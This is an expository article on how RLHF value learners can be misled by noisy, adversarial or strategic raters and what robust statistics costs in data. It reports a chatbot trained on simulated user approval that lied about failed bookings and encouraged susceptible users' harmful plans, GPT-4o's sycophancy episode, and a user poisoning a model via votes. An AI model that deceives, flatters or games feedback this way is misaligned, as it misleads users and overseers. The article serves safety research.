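# The cost in learning efficiency of making value learners resistant to manipulation

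## How an AI system learns values from people, and who might mislead it

A value learner is a system that estimates what people want from their feedback and then acts on that estimate. Chatbots are the most familiar example. Their developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they ask people to judge answers and train the system to produce the kind those people prefer. A rater is a person or account that supplies these judgments. Anyone who can distort the judgments can change what the system learns. Manipulation is any influence on the feedback intended to make the system learn something different from what honest feedback would teach it. Developers can guard against manipulation, such as by discounting unusual answers or trusting new raters slowly, but every known protection has a drawback, even when all the raters are honest.

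### Learning from comparisons

The standard way to train a chatbot on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's opinions on chatbot answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, and that choice is one label.

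From many such labels the developer fits a reward model, a program that assigns a number, the reward, to any answer. The labels contain only choices and no numbers, so the fit needs an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, a rater picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. To fit the model, the developer finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. If raters chose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference is about 1. Adding ten to every reward would change none of the probabilities, so the developer can learn only the differences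 between rewards from comparisons, not their absolute levels. The reward model computes its scores from a language model's internal representation of the text, so a label on one pair of answers, whether true or false, also shifts the scores of similar answers that nobody compared.

Last comes the policy, the language model that will actually talk to users. The developer trains it to maximise

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

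The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and τ sets its weight in the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only an estimate, and without the penalty a policy will tend to find answers that the reward model overrates. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the labels. The best known, direct preference optimisation, still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

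### Why careful labels are scarce

Sample complexity is the number of labels, n, that a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy. Suppose the true difference between two answers is 1 and the developer wants to estimate it with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 0.1. That takes about 510 comparisons of the pair. Halving the error to 0.05 takes about 2,030, because the error shrinks only with the square root of n. If the true difference is 3, even a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2,200 comparisons, because raters almost always choose the same answer and, as Liu and colleagues point out, a comparison with a nearly certain outcome carries little information. A reward model needs fewer labels than these figures suggest because it pools evidence across similar answers, but its error still shrinks only with the square root of n.

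One human preference label costs $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey. A judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but have biases that run through the whole dataset, so AI labels can't simply replace human ones. The companies that organise raters also cannot meet demand, according to Lambert, and a fairly small contract of about $500,000 delivers its data in batches over six weeks. Buyers can expect to throw out more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still agreeing on how to do the work.

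Even willing raters contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they picked the same side 68.0% of the time. If a rater leans one way on each pair and follows that leaning with probability p each time, the two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% then corresponds to p = 0.8, so one answer in five would go against the rater's own leaning. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and real comparisons vary in difficulty.

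Developers can ask several raters about each item, but labelling costs rise in proportion to the number of raters. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of how people rate written and spoken responses, found that moderate consistency took three to four raters per item. Good agreement took about nine raters for audio, while nine were not quite enough for text.

### Four threats

Feedback can mislead a learner in four ways, which differ in what the source of the trouble controls.

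Nobody controls random errors. Raters get tired or click the wrong button, and their mistakes fall on both sides. Suppose honest raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and random mistakes reverse one label in ten. A now wins about 68% of comparisons, still a clear majority, and a developer who knows the error rate can recover the original figure just by collecting more labels. But careless errors are not always random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets and found that raters' inconsistency was biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Such errors do not cancel out, so collecting more labels from the same people only makes the learner more confident in the wrong number.

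An adversary controls a share of the data, written ε, and can fill it with whatever does the most damage. If the adversary controls a tenth of the labels on the same pair and always votes for B, A's share drops from 73% to 66%, whether there are a hundred labels or a million. Honest raters with a slightly weaker preference for A would have produced the same data, so no method can reliably tell the two situations apart from the votes alone. The error that remains however much data the learner collects is called the error floor. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user with ordinary access could change how a model behaves for everyone, using only prompts and votes.

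A strategic rater controls only their own answers and wants a particular outcome, not damage for its own sake. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) treats strategic raters as a different problem from adversaries. In its example, one rater who strongly disagrees with all the others falsely claims to care a great deal about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody. The false claim gives this rater enough influence over an existing RLHF method to make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. Because strategic raters respond to incentives, the designer can use a strategyproof method, under which no rater can gain by misreporting, though this is useless against someone who only wants to cause damage.

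Whether a rating counts as misreporting depends on the rater's job. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgment to new cases, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority because they represent the public. A rater who marks down an answer because it offends their politics is corrupting the data if the company hired them to apply its content policy, but is doing their job if it recruited them to represent the public.

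Finally, the learner can influence the answers through its own actions. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. A child who takes banking as the goal gets a reward of 10, and one who takes medicine gets 1. If the child knows in advance that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, and a child who wants the larger reward asks the mother. Neither parent lied, so checking the honesty of raters would not reveal the problem. The remedy has to make the learning process uninfluenceable, which means that its target depends only on facts about the world and not on what the learner does.

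In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on approval and disapproval from users simulated by another language model. The chatbot learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, because users who could not see the failure approved. In a therapy-like setting, even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, it learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans while behaving normally with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiments do not show how often real users would give such feedback.

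### A deployed case: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

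Automated evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the basis of the positive results. The company began a full rollback on 28 April. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

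In this account, users voted honestly and training moved the model towards whatever drew approval. The trial then measured success largely by approval too, so it was poorly suited to detecting the problem. The case most resembles the learner that influences its own feedback. It is weaker evidence about deliberate manipulation, since OpenAI describes no attacker and attributes the problem to a combination of changes.

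### What a protection can cost

Protecting a learner against manipulation may increase the number of labels it needs (its sample complexity), lower its final accuracy, or reduce the reward it earns while learning. Final accuracy is how close the learner ends up to what people want once it stops collecting data. Some protections lower it permanently, and Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a strategyproof method falls short of the best policy even with unlimited labels. Reward lost while learning matters when a system serves people during its training, because each bad answer then hurts someone. Christiano's doctoral dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant online learning*, studies a learner that does not know which of its users are honest and which may report anything at all. The dissertation measures the honest users' total loss against what they would have lost under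 the single best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight.

We can't say how much a learner gives up to be robust until we specify both the threat and the quantity being measured. Suppose a simple protection replaces each label with a majority vote of nine raters, and honest raters independently pick the better answer 80% of the time. With only random error, the majority is right 98% of the time. If an adversary controls a tenth of the votes and they land on panels at random, the majority is right 92% of the time. But if the adversary can choose where to vote, it can use that tenth to take five of the nine seats on 18% of the panels, which lowers accuracy to about 80%, no better than one honest rater. A strategic rater gains nothing by exaggerating, since a vote for A counts the same however strongly the rater claims to feel, at least if they care only about that one comparison. The panel also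 offers no protection if the learner has found a flattering answer that all nine raters like.

The panel's effect on learning efficiency varies just as much. The panel uses nine labels per comparison instead of one. With a fixed budget of 9,000 labels, it covers 1,000 comparisons instead of 9,000, which may make the reward model less accurate. Free and unlimited labels would avoid that loss. If the system is already serving users while the votes come in, each correction waits for nine votes instead of one, and people receive the worse answer in the meantime.

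If a system ignores all feedback, nobody can manipulate it through its raters and it needs no labels, but it learns nothing. It stays as good or bad as its designers' first guess, and if that guess was wrong, the lost reward keeps growing for as long as the system runs. Some protections come close to this extreme. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that a strategyproof method without further assumptions must either obey one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options, and so it disregards most of what people report.

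In RLHF, a developer can approach the limit gradually by raising τ, the weight on staying near the starting model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which the starting model gives equally often, and the learned reward is 1 higher for the better answer. With τ = 1, the trained policy gives the better answer 73% of the time, or 27% if an attacker reverses the learned difference. With τ = 10, these figures are 52.5% and 47.5%. Raising τ from 1 to 10 therefore reduces the damage the attacker can do from 46 percentage points to 5, but also reduces the improvement from honest feedback over the starting model from 23 points to 2.5.

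## What robust estimators cost when all the data are honest

Most protections fall between ignoring feedback and taking every rating at face value. Statisticians have studied such methods, called robust statistics, since the 1960s and have worked out how much accuracy each one loses when nobody is cheating. Their basic problem is to estimate one number from many noisy readings, which is simpler than training a chatbot. Suppose raters score how harmful an answer is, and their honest scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around a central value. The developer can estimate that value with the mean of the scores, or guard against false scores by using the median, the middle score when all are put in order. Both estimates approach the central value as honest scores accumulate, but the median does so more slowly.

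### The mean and the median

The difference in learning speed between two methods can be measured by their relative efficiency, which Hallin, in *Asymptotic relative efficiency*, defines as the ratio of the sample sizes at which they reach the same performance. The mean is the natural benchmark because it is the most accurate estimator for normal data. For n normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the variance of the mean is σ²/n, and in large samples the variance of the median is (π/2)σ²/n. The median therefore has a relative efficiency of 2/π, or about 0.64, and needs about 57% more scores to match the mean's accuracy.

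If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 scores with the mean and 628 with the median. A developer who spent $500,000 on scores and used the median would get the same accuracy as one who spent about $320,000 and used the mean.

The median loses this information because it depends only on which side of the centre each score falls, and not on how far away it is. The influence function makes this exact. It measures how far an estimate moves when a tiny share ε of the data moves to some value x:

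influence of x = limit, as ε → 0, of (new estimate − old estimate) / ε

When new scores at x make up a small fraction ε of the data, the mean shifts by ε(x − mean), so the influence of x is its distance from the mean, which has no upper limit. For the median, suppose the honest scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the new scores all lie above the centre. The median must move up past about ε/2 of the honest scores to stay in the middle of the ranking. The density of honest scores at the centre is 0.399, so the median moves by about ε/(2 × 0.399), or 1.25ε, however far above the centre the new scores lie. Its influence function is therefore constant at 1.25 above the centre and −1.25 below it.

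An estimator's efficiency follows from how much each score influences it. Rousseeuw (2019) explains in *Robust Statistics*, a set of course slides, that the variance per score is the average squared influence over the honest data. This is 1 for the mean and 1.25², or about 1.57, for the median. The median is noisier because a score just above the centre affects it as much as an extreme score does, while the same score hardly affects the mean.

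Influence describes the effect of a small amount of bad data, while the breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that an adversary must replace to push the estimate as far as they like. Replacing one reading is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero in large samples. The median's breakdown point is one half, and no estimator that shifts along with its data can do better, because beyond one half the false data are the majority. Rousseeuw gives the example of the logarithms of ten people's incomes, one of which is about $4 million. Including that person raises the mean from 9.97 to 10.49, which is like raising a typical income from $21,000 to $36,000, but raises the median only from 9.96 to 9.98.

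A rating scale with fixed ends already limits how far a false score can move the mean. On a scale from 0 to 10, one false score among a hundred can move it by at most 0.1. The mean is most dangerous when raters can enter any number, or when software converts their feedback into an unbounded number.

### How Huber's estimator caps influence

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a compromise between the mean and the median. His estimator treats ordinary scores as the mean does and limits the pull of distant ones. With the cap at b standard deviations, the calculation goes as follows:

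1. Start from a provisional centre, such as the median.
2. Measure each score's distance from that centre, in standard deviations, counting distances below it as negative.
3. Replace any distance above b with b, and any distance below −b with −b.
4. Add up the results. If the total is positive, move the centre up, and if it is negative, move it down. Stop when the total is zero.

Suppose five raters give scores of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10, where honest scores have a standard deviation of 1 and Huber's estimator caps each score's distance from the estimate at 1.345. Starting from the median of 5, the distances are −1, 0, 0, 1 and 5, and the last is capped at 1.345. Their sum is positive, so the estimate rises until the capped distances sum to zero, which happens at 5.34. The mean is 6. If the last rater had typed 100 by mistake, the mean would be 24 and Huber's estimate would still be 5.34.

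A very wide cap turns Huber's estimator into the mean, and a cap close to zero turns it into the median. *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models* (2026) includes a formula for the variance at any cap in between, relative to the mean's, when the data are normal:

variance ratio = (average squared distance after capping) / (share of scores within the cap)²

At a cap of 1.345 this is 0.710 / 0.821², or 1.053. The relative efficiency is 0.95, so the developer needs about 5% more scores. The other rows of the table come from the same formula.

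| Cap, in standard deviations | Honest scores beyond the cap | Relative efficiency | Extra scores needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap (mean) | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.99 | 1% |
| 1.345 | 18% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 0.84 | 19% |
| Close to 0 (median) | 100% | 0.64 | 57% |

The cap at 1.345 affects 18% of honest scores but reduces efficiency by only 5%, since a capped score still counts towards the estimate and loses only the excess. Someone might still choose the median, which needs 57% more data than the mean, because it minimizes the worst error an adversary can cause short of breakdown. Rousseeuw notes that Huber's estimator has a breakdown point of one half at any cap, but that this worst error grows as the cap widens.

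Two methods with the same efficiency on honest data can also offer different protection. A trimmed mean that discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest has the same influence function on normal data as Huber's estimator with a cap of 1.349, and so the same efficiency. But the trimmed mean's breakdown point is only one quarter, since an adversary who controls more than a quarter of the scores can put false ones among those the developer keeps.

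### Huber's minimax theorem

Huber also proved that capping is the best possible response to a particular threat. In his model a share 1 − ε of the data is normal and an adversary chooses the distribution of the remaining share ε, with one restriction: it must be symmetric about the true centre. The developer picks an estimator, the adversary picks the worst distribution for it, and the score is the estimator's variance in large samples. Among estimators that shift along with the data, Huber's has the smallest worst-case variance, provided the cap suits ε. The best cap b satisfies

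2φ(b)/b − 2Φ(−b) = ε/(1 − ε)

where φ is the normal density and Φ(−b) is the share of normal data below −b. A cap of 1.345 is the best choice when the adversary controls about 5.8% of the data, and 1.14 is the best when they control 10%.

The proof finds a choice for the developer and a choice for the adversary such that neither gains by switching. *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) restates the main step, which is that the adversary's best choice is the distribution with the least Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data of a given shape reveal their centre. That distribution is normal in the middle and has longer tails beyond b. For data of exactly this shape, the most accurate estimator caps distances at b, so the developer has no reason to switch. The adversary doesn't either, because all the false scores already lie beyond the cap, where each does as much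 damage as it can. The worst-case variance is the reciprocal of that smallest information. At ε = 5.8% it is 1.29 times the mean's variance on clean data, while the mean's own worst-case variance has no upper limit.

The symmetry restriction matters a lot for value learning, because a manipulator usually wants to push the estimate in one direction. One-sided false scores shift the estimate and make it noisier, but variance measures only the noise. Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, allowed lopsided contamination, judged estimators by their mean squared error (the variance plus the square of the shift) and reached a similar minimax result. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, found the best estimators for criteria that combine the shift with the variance. The shift is the more serious problem in large datasets, because it adds to the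 error floor.

The theorem also requires the developer to know ε. If ε is unknown, *Consequences of Higher Order Asymptotics for the MSE of M-estimators on Neighborhoods* (2010) recommends a cap of about 0.7. This cap never loses more than about 18% relative to the best choice in a model where the contaminated share shrinks as the sample grows.

### Premium and protection

Scientists had argued about how to treat stray readings since the nineteenth century, but Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, complained that they had always treated the question as a significance test. They debated how often a rule should reject good readings without explaining why that rate mattered. Anscombe compared a rejection rule to a fire insurance policy. A householder wants to know the premium, how much protection the policy gives if there is a fire, and how likely a fire is. For a rejection rule, the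 premium is the percentage increase in the variance of the estimate when every reading is good and comes from the same normal distribution. The protection is the reduction in variance, or in mean squared error, when some readings are spurious.

In a large sample of good readings with a known standard deviation, rejecting readings more than 3.14 standard deviations from the mean increases the variance of the estimated mean by 2%. Raising the limit to 3.37 reduces the increase to 1%. The 3.14 limit rejects fewer than two good readings in a thousand, but these are the most distant ones, so losing them has a disproportionate effect on the mean. Anscombe points out that rounding readings to the nearest half a standard deviation also adds about 2% to the variance, and that statisticians commonly recommended such rounding just to make the arithmetic easier.

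Guttman and Smith (1969), in *Investigation of Rules for Dealing With Outliers in Small Samples*, calculated how much protection different rules give at a given premium. One of their rules, Winsorising, replaces the most suspicious reading with the nearest remaining one. They applied it to samples of ten readings, one of them false, with a known standard deviation and a premium of 5%. The rule reduced the mean squared error by 88% when the false reading was off by ten standard deviations, by 71% when it was off by six, and by 24% when it was off by three. When the false reading was off by only one standard deviation, the rule made the estimate slightly worse.

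Lowering the premium to 1% barely changed protection against errors of six standard deviations, which went from 71% to 70%, but cut protection against errors of three from 24% to 17%. A developer who worries only about very large errors can therefore choose a low premium, since a higher one mainly adds protection against moderate errors. A deliberate attacker, however, can learn the rule and keep each false score moderate, where protection is weaker. Anscombe also assumed that errors in different readings are independent, which is reasonable for a misread instrument but not for accounts working together.

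False scores are also hard to detect in small panels if the developer does not know how much honest raters usually vary. With three readings, and a rule set to add 2% to the variance when all the data are honest, Anscombe's method rejects an extreme reading only if it is more than 82 times as far from the middle one as the other extreme is. He called the rule "utterly useless and absurd" in this case. A developer who buys three ratings per item needs to estimate the usual spread from many other items before trying to detect a false score on any one.

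All of these figures assume that honest data are exactly normal, and real data seldom are. Hampel (2001), in *Robust statistics*, writes that even high-quality measurements have slightly longer tails than the normal distribution, and that the mean and related methods typically lose 10% to 50% of their efficiency on such data compared with better estimators. For the Laplace distribution, an extreme case with a sharp peak and long tails, the median is the most efficient estimator, and the mean needs twice as many readings to match its precision. The 5% figure for Huber's estimator therefore applies to exactly normal data. On real honest scores, the estimator may lose less efficiency than that, or even be more efficient than the mean.

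### When honest scores are lopsided

A developer can make up for a robust estimator's lower efficiency by collecting more scores, as long as the estimator converges to the right value. In Huber's model, honest errors are symmetric, so the mean, the median and every capped estimate in between converge to the same value, but judgments of harm are often asymmetric.

Suppose 90 raters score an answer's harm as 0 and 10 sincerely score it as 10. The mean is 1 and the median is 0. Adding more raters in the same proportions changes neither value.

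For other robust methods, the answer depends on details that a developer might choose without much thought. The standard deviation of these scores is 3. If the developer sets Huber's cap at 1.345 times that, the estimate is 0.45. Hampel recommends basing the scale on the median distance of the scores from their median, because a few wild scores cannot inflate it. But here that distance is zero, so the cap and the estimate are both 0. A rule that rejects scores more than 3.14 standard deviations from the mean keeps all ten dissenters, who are exactly 3 standard deviations from it, and returns 1. If nine people in a hundred dissent instead of ten, each dissenter is about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule removes them one after another and the estimate drops from 0.9 to 0.

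Widening the cap as data accumulate is one way to avoid the changed target. *Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models* (2016) proves that if the cap grows at least in proportion to the square root of n, the gap between the estimate's target and the true mean becomes negligible next to the random error, even for lopsided data. This works well against a few gross errors but not against an adversary who controls a fixed share of the data, because the cap limits each false score less as the dataset grows. If scores run from 0 to 10, the cap eventually covers the whole scale and the estimator becomes the mean again.

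### The sincere-minority objection

Robust methods reduce the influence of unusual scores because gross errors and lies are often unusual, but so are the sincere views of a minority. Critics can fairly object that a value learner built this way will silence people for disagreeing, most reliably when they are few and feel strongly. The ten raters who scored the answer 10 may belong to the group that the answer insults, and may be the only panel members who recognised the insult. Coyne calls this sort of failure "majoritarian collapse", in which a developer neglects a minority's preferences where ethics requires attention to them, and traces it partly to procedures that remove outliers or average them away as noise. Statisticians have given similar warnings about physical data. Hampel's example is a survey point that seems to have moved. The reading may be a blunder, but if the ground has shifted,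 it is the most important reading in the set.

An estimate can't be judged right or wrong until the developer has decided what it is meant to estimate. Anscombe argued that in farming and industry, when the subject is the output of a process, the mean yield is "inescapably what ought to be measured", whatever the advantages of the median. For human judgments, the goal depends on why the developer asked these people. In Coyne's account of the possible roles of raters, the right estimate for the same 90 zeros and 10 tens depends on which role the raters have.

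If the raters are a sample of public opinion, their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure. A tenth of people consider the answer extremely harmful, and the developer should record that proportion, which a median of 0 would erase. Coyne argues that it is inappropriate here to ask for a yes-or-no verdict or to check raters by how well they agree with one another, since a divided public ought to produce divided raters. The developer has to protect against manipulation by controlling who enters the sample, for example by recruiting people at random, rather than by discounting what they say.

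When raters judge a matter of fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, a lopsided split usually means that the minority is mistaken. If each rater independently gets such questions right 80% of the time, a split of 90 to 10 favours the majority by odds of more than 10⁴⁸ to 1. Real raters share sources and misconceptions, so the true odds are much lower, but a median or a majority vote still loses little accuracy. The exception is when the ten know something that the others don't. If they are the only pharmacists on the panel, the robust estimate discards the best evidence available. Coyne therefore recommends choosing raters for their expertise on factual questions and including people from many different situations on questions of harm, because outsiders often fail to foresee how a decision will hurt someone. Hampel's advice to set outliers aside for separate examination also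 fits this case well, and here it means asking the ten why they disagreed.

If the raters have authority and the developer has agreed to be bound by them, the estimate is a decision, and the developer needs a fair rule for making it. Majority rule is the usual default, and under it a result of 0 can be legitimate even if the ten raters in the minority are right. But removing raters for holding unusual views is different from outvoting them, because it expels members of what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". Coyne adds that majority rule is easier to justify when people vote on many issues and those who lose on one can win on another. If the same tenth of raters loses every time, majority rule is harder to justify, and the developer may need to give their group extra weight.

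Companies have made this choice in different ways, often without saying so. In Coyne's account, OpenAI selected raters for its 2022 InstructGPT project partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, and said openly that it aimed to match those researchers' preferences. Dropping dissenters makes sense for that goal. In work from the same year, Anthropic's researchers did not filter raters by agreement and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate questions, so a developer could take a majority vote on a medication dose and still keep the full spread of opinion on whether a joke is offensive.

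Choosing the goal first answers part of the objection, because the median is unfair to the ten raters only if the developer should have been estimating something else. But the developer still can't tell whether the ten are sincere, since one attacker with ten accounts could submit the same scores. The developer may be ignoring ten sincere people if the estimate is 0, or letting ten fake accounts raise it by a full point if it is 1.

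## The error that remains however much data is collected

Collecting more scores in the same proportions will not show whether the ten dissenters are sincere or fake. This ambiguity creates a minimum error, which statisticians can calculate.

### Huber's contamination model

The calculation uses the model that Huber introduced in 1964, but without the symmetry restriction in his minimax theorem. Every reading comes from the mixture

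(1 − ε)P + εQ

Here P is the distribution of honest readings and Q is any distribution the adversary chooses. Each reading is honest with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from the adversary. The adversary may know the developer's method and choose Q to defeat it, but can't see or alter the honest readings.

In the earlier example of raters choosing between answers A and B, an adversary with a tenth of the votes cut A's share from 73% to 65.7% by always voting for B. A developer who sees only the 65.7% and knows that ε is 0.1 can't tell exactly what share of the honest raters chose A. It is 73% if all the false votes went to B, 61.9% if they all went to A, and somewhere in between if they were split. Collecting more votes would not narrow this range. The guess with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 67.4%, which could still be off by 5.6 percentage points.

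The same argument works for any kind of data. Nobody can tell two honest distributions P₁ and P₂ apart if the adversary can find Q₁ and Q₂ that make the mixtures identical:

(1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂

Rearranging gives (1 − ε)(P₁ − P₂) = ε(Q₂ − Q₁), so the false readings must offset the whole difference between the honest distributions. An adversary who controls a share ε of the readings can do this whenever the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂ is at most ε/(1 − ε). That distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. For votes, it is the difference in A's share. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 11.1 percentage points, the width of the range from 61.9% to 73%.

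### The modulus of continuity

Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, turn this argument into a general theorem. They use a quantity called the modulus of continuity, which goes back to work by the statisticians Donoho and Liu:

ω(ε) = the largest loss L(θ₁, θ₂) between two values θ₁ and θ₂ whose honest distributions are within total variation distance ε/(1 − ε)

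The loss is whatever measure of error the developer chooses, such as the squared distance between the estimate and the truth. If the data can't distinguish θ₁ from θ₂, any estimate must be at least half the distance between them away from one of the two. The theorem says that the worst-case loss of the best possible method is at least of order

max(clean rate, ω(ε))

where the clean rate is the best worst-case loss when nobody contaminates the data. For the problems in their paper, Chen and colleagues also find methods that match this bound.

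They call the modulus "the price of robustness", which is slightly misleading, because an unprotected method suffers at least as much damage and usually far more. The modulus measures the damage that no protection can prevent. The premium, by contrast, is the learning efficiency that a protected method loses when all the data are honest.

When scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an adversary who controls 1% of the data can make two averages 0.025 apart look identical. Any estimate of the average can therefore be wrong by about 0.013, half that gap, however much data is collected. False scores that all err in one direction can shift the ordinary median by at most 1.25 times the fraction of data the adversary controls, which is also about 0.013 here. In large samples, no estimator can have a smaller worst-case error than the median against such one-sided false scores.

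Other targets have higher floors. A developer who follows Coyne's advice to keep the full spread of opinion has to estimate how common each opinion is, which means estimating the height of the distribution of honest scores at particular points. *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* (Liu and Gao, 2018) shows that the floor on the squared error is of order ε^(2β/(β+1)), where β measures how smooth the honest distribution is. Ignoring constants, with β = 1 and ε = 0.01 the squared error is about 0.01 and the error about 0.1, compared with an error of about 0.01 for an average.

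The error floor is higher because the developer has to count the scores in a narrow window around the point, and the adversary can put every false score inside that window. Widening the window reduces the effect of the false scores but also makes the estimate less specific to that point. If the false scores must themselves follow a smooth distribution, the adversary can't concentrate them in the window, and the floor drops back to order ε or less.

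### A hundred scores at once

Value learners usually estimate many quantities together. Suppose each rater scores the same d answers, and honest scores are independent across answers and normally distributed, with an unknown average for each answer and a standard deviation of 1. One reading is now a rater's full set of d scores, and n is the number of these sets. The error is the straight-line distance between the vectors of estimated and true averages, so its square is the sum of the squared errors on the d answers.

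Chen and colleagues prove that the best worst-case squared error is of order

max(d/n, ε²)

The clean rate is d/n because each of the d averages contributes about 1/n. The second term does not depend on d, because the total variation distance between two such distributions depends only on the distance between their centres. An adversary who controls 1% of the raters can therefore force an error of about 0.01 on one answer, or about 0.001 on each of a hundred answers, but can't force 0.01 on all hundred if the developer uses the best method.

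The two terms are equal when n = d/ε². With 100 answers, this happens at about 1,000,000 raters if 1% of raters are false, and at about 40,000 if 5% are. The table gives the square root of the formula without constants, so it shows only roughly where extra data stops helping.

| Raters (n), each scoring 100 answers | Error with no false raters | Error with 1% false | Error with 5% false |
|---|---|---|---|
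| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 40,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Below the crossing point, the error of a protected learner shrinks as fast as it would on clean data, though protection may still require more data by a constant factor, such as the 57% more scores that the ordinary median needs. Above the crossing point, more data barely reduces the error. A developer with 5% false raters and 40,000 readings would get almost no benefit from another million, and can improve the result only by reducing ε, for example by vetting raters. But vetting alone doesn't help much either, because if the developer cuts ε to 1% and still has 40,000 readings, the error stays near 0.05. Reaching 0.01 takes 25 times as many readings.

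All of this assumes that the adversary's share stays constant as the data grow. If an attacker has a fixed number of accounts, their share shrinks as the dataset grows, and the floor falls too. Chen and colleagues note that the error in this problem can shrink to zero if the number of false readings grows more slowly than n.

### Tukey's median

The method that reaches max(d/n, ε²) is Tukey's median, a version of the median for many dimensions that the statistician John Tukey proposed in 1975. Any flat boundary through a point splits the data in two. The point's depth is the smallest share of readings found on either side, across all possible directions of the boundary. Tukey's median is the deepest point, and in one dimension it is the ordinary median.

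A simpler method, the coordinatewise median, takes the ordinary median of the scores for each answer separately. On clean data its error shrinks at the same rate as that of Tukey's median. With contaminated data its worst-case squared error is of order d × max(1/n, ε²). With 100 answers (d = 100) and 1% false raters (ε = 0.01), its error, the square root of that quantity, levels off near 0.1 as n grows, compared with 0.01 for Tukey's median.

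The adversary can cause this by having every false rater give an extremely high score to all 100 answers. Each answer's median then rises by only about 0.013, but together these shifts move the estimate 0.127 from the true centre. Tukey's median prevents this because it also takes into account the direction in which all the scores rise together. In a large sample, a cut perpendicular to that direction through the coordinatewise median leaves only 45.5% of the raters on the high side. Every cut through the true centre leaves at least 49.5% on each side, so the true centre is deeper and the shifted point can't be Tukey's median.

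Chen and colleagues also compare how many false readings each method can tolerate without losing the clean rate. Tukey's median can tolerate about √(nd) and the coordinatewise median only about √n. With 10,000 raters and 100 answers, that is about 1,000 false raters for Tukey's median and 100 for the coordinatewise median. But Tukey's median can break down once the adversary controls a third of the data, while the coordinatewise median works until the adversary controls half.

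### The price of fast computation

Checking every direction takes far too long when there are many dimensions. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the exact Tukey median as computationally infeasible in high dimensions, and Chen and colleagues recommend their related estimators for practical use only up to about ten dimensions. Computer scientists have therefore looked for polynomial-time methods, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n and d. According to *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017), most earlier techniques were intractable or tolerated only a tiny fraction of errors. The paper's methods tolerate a constant fraction of errors in any number of dimensions and need close to the minimum amount of data.

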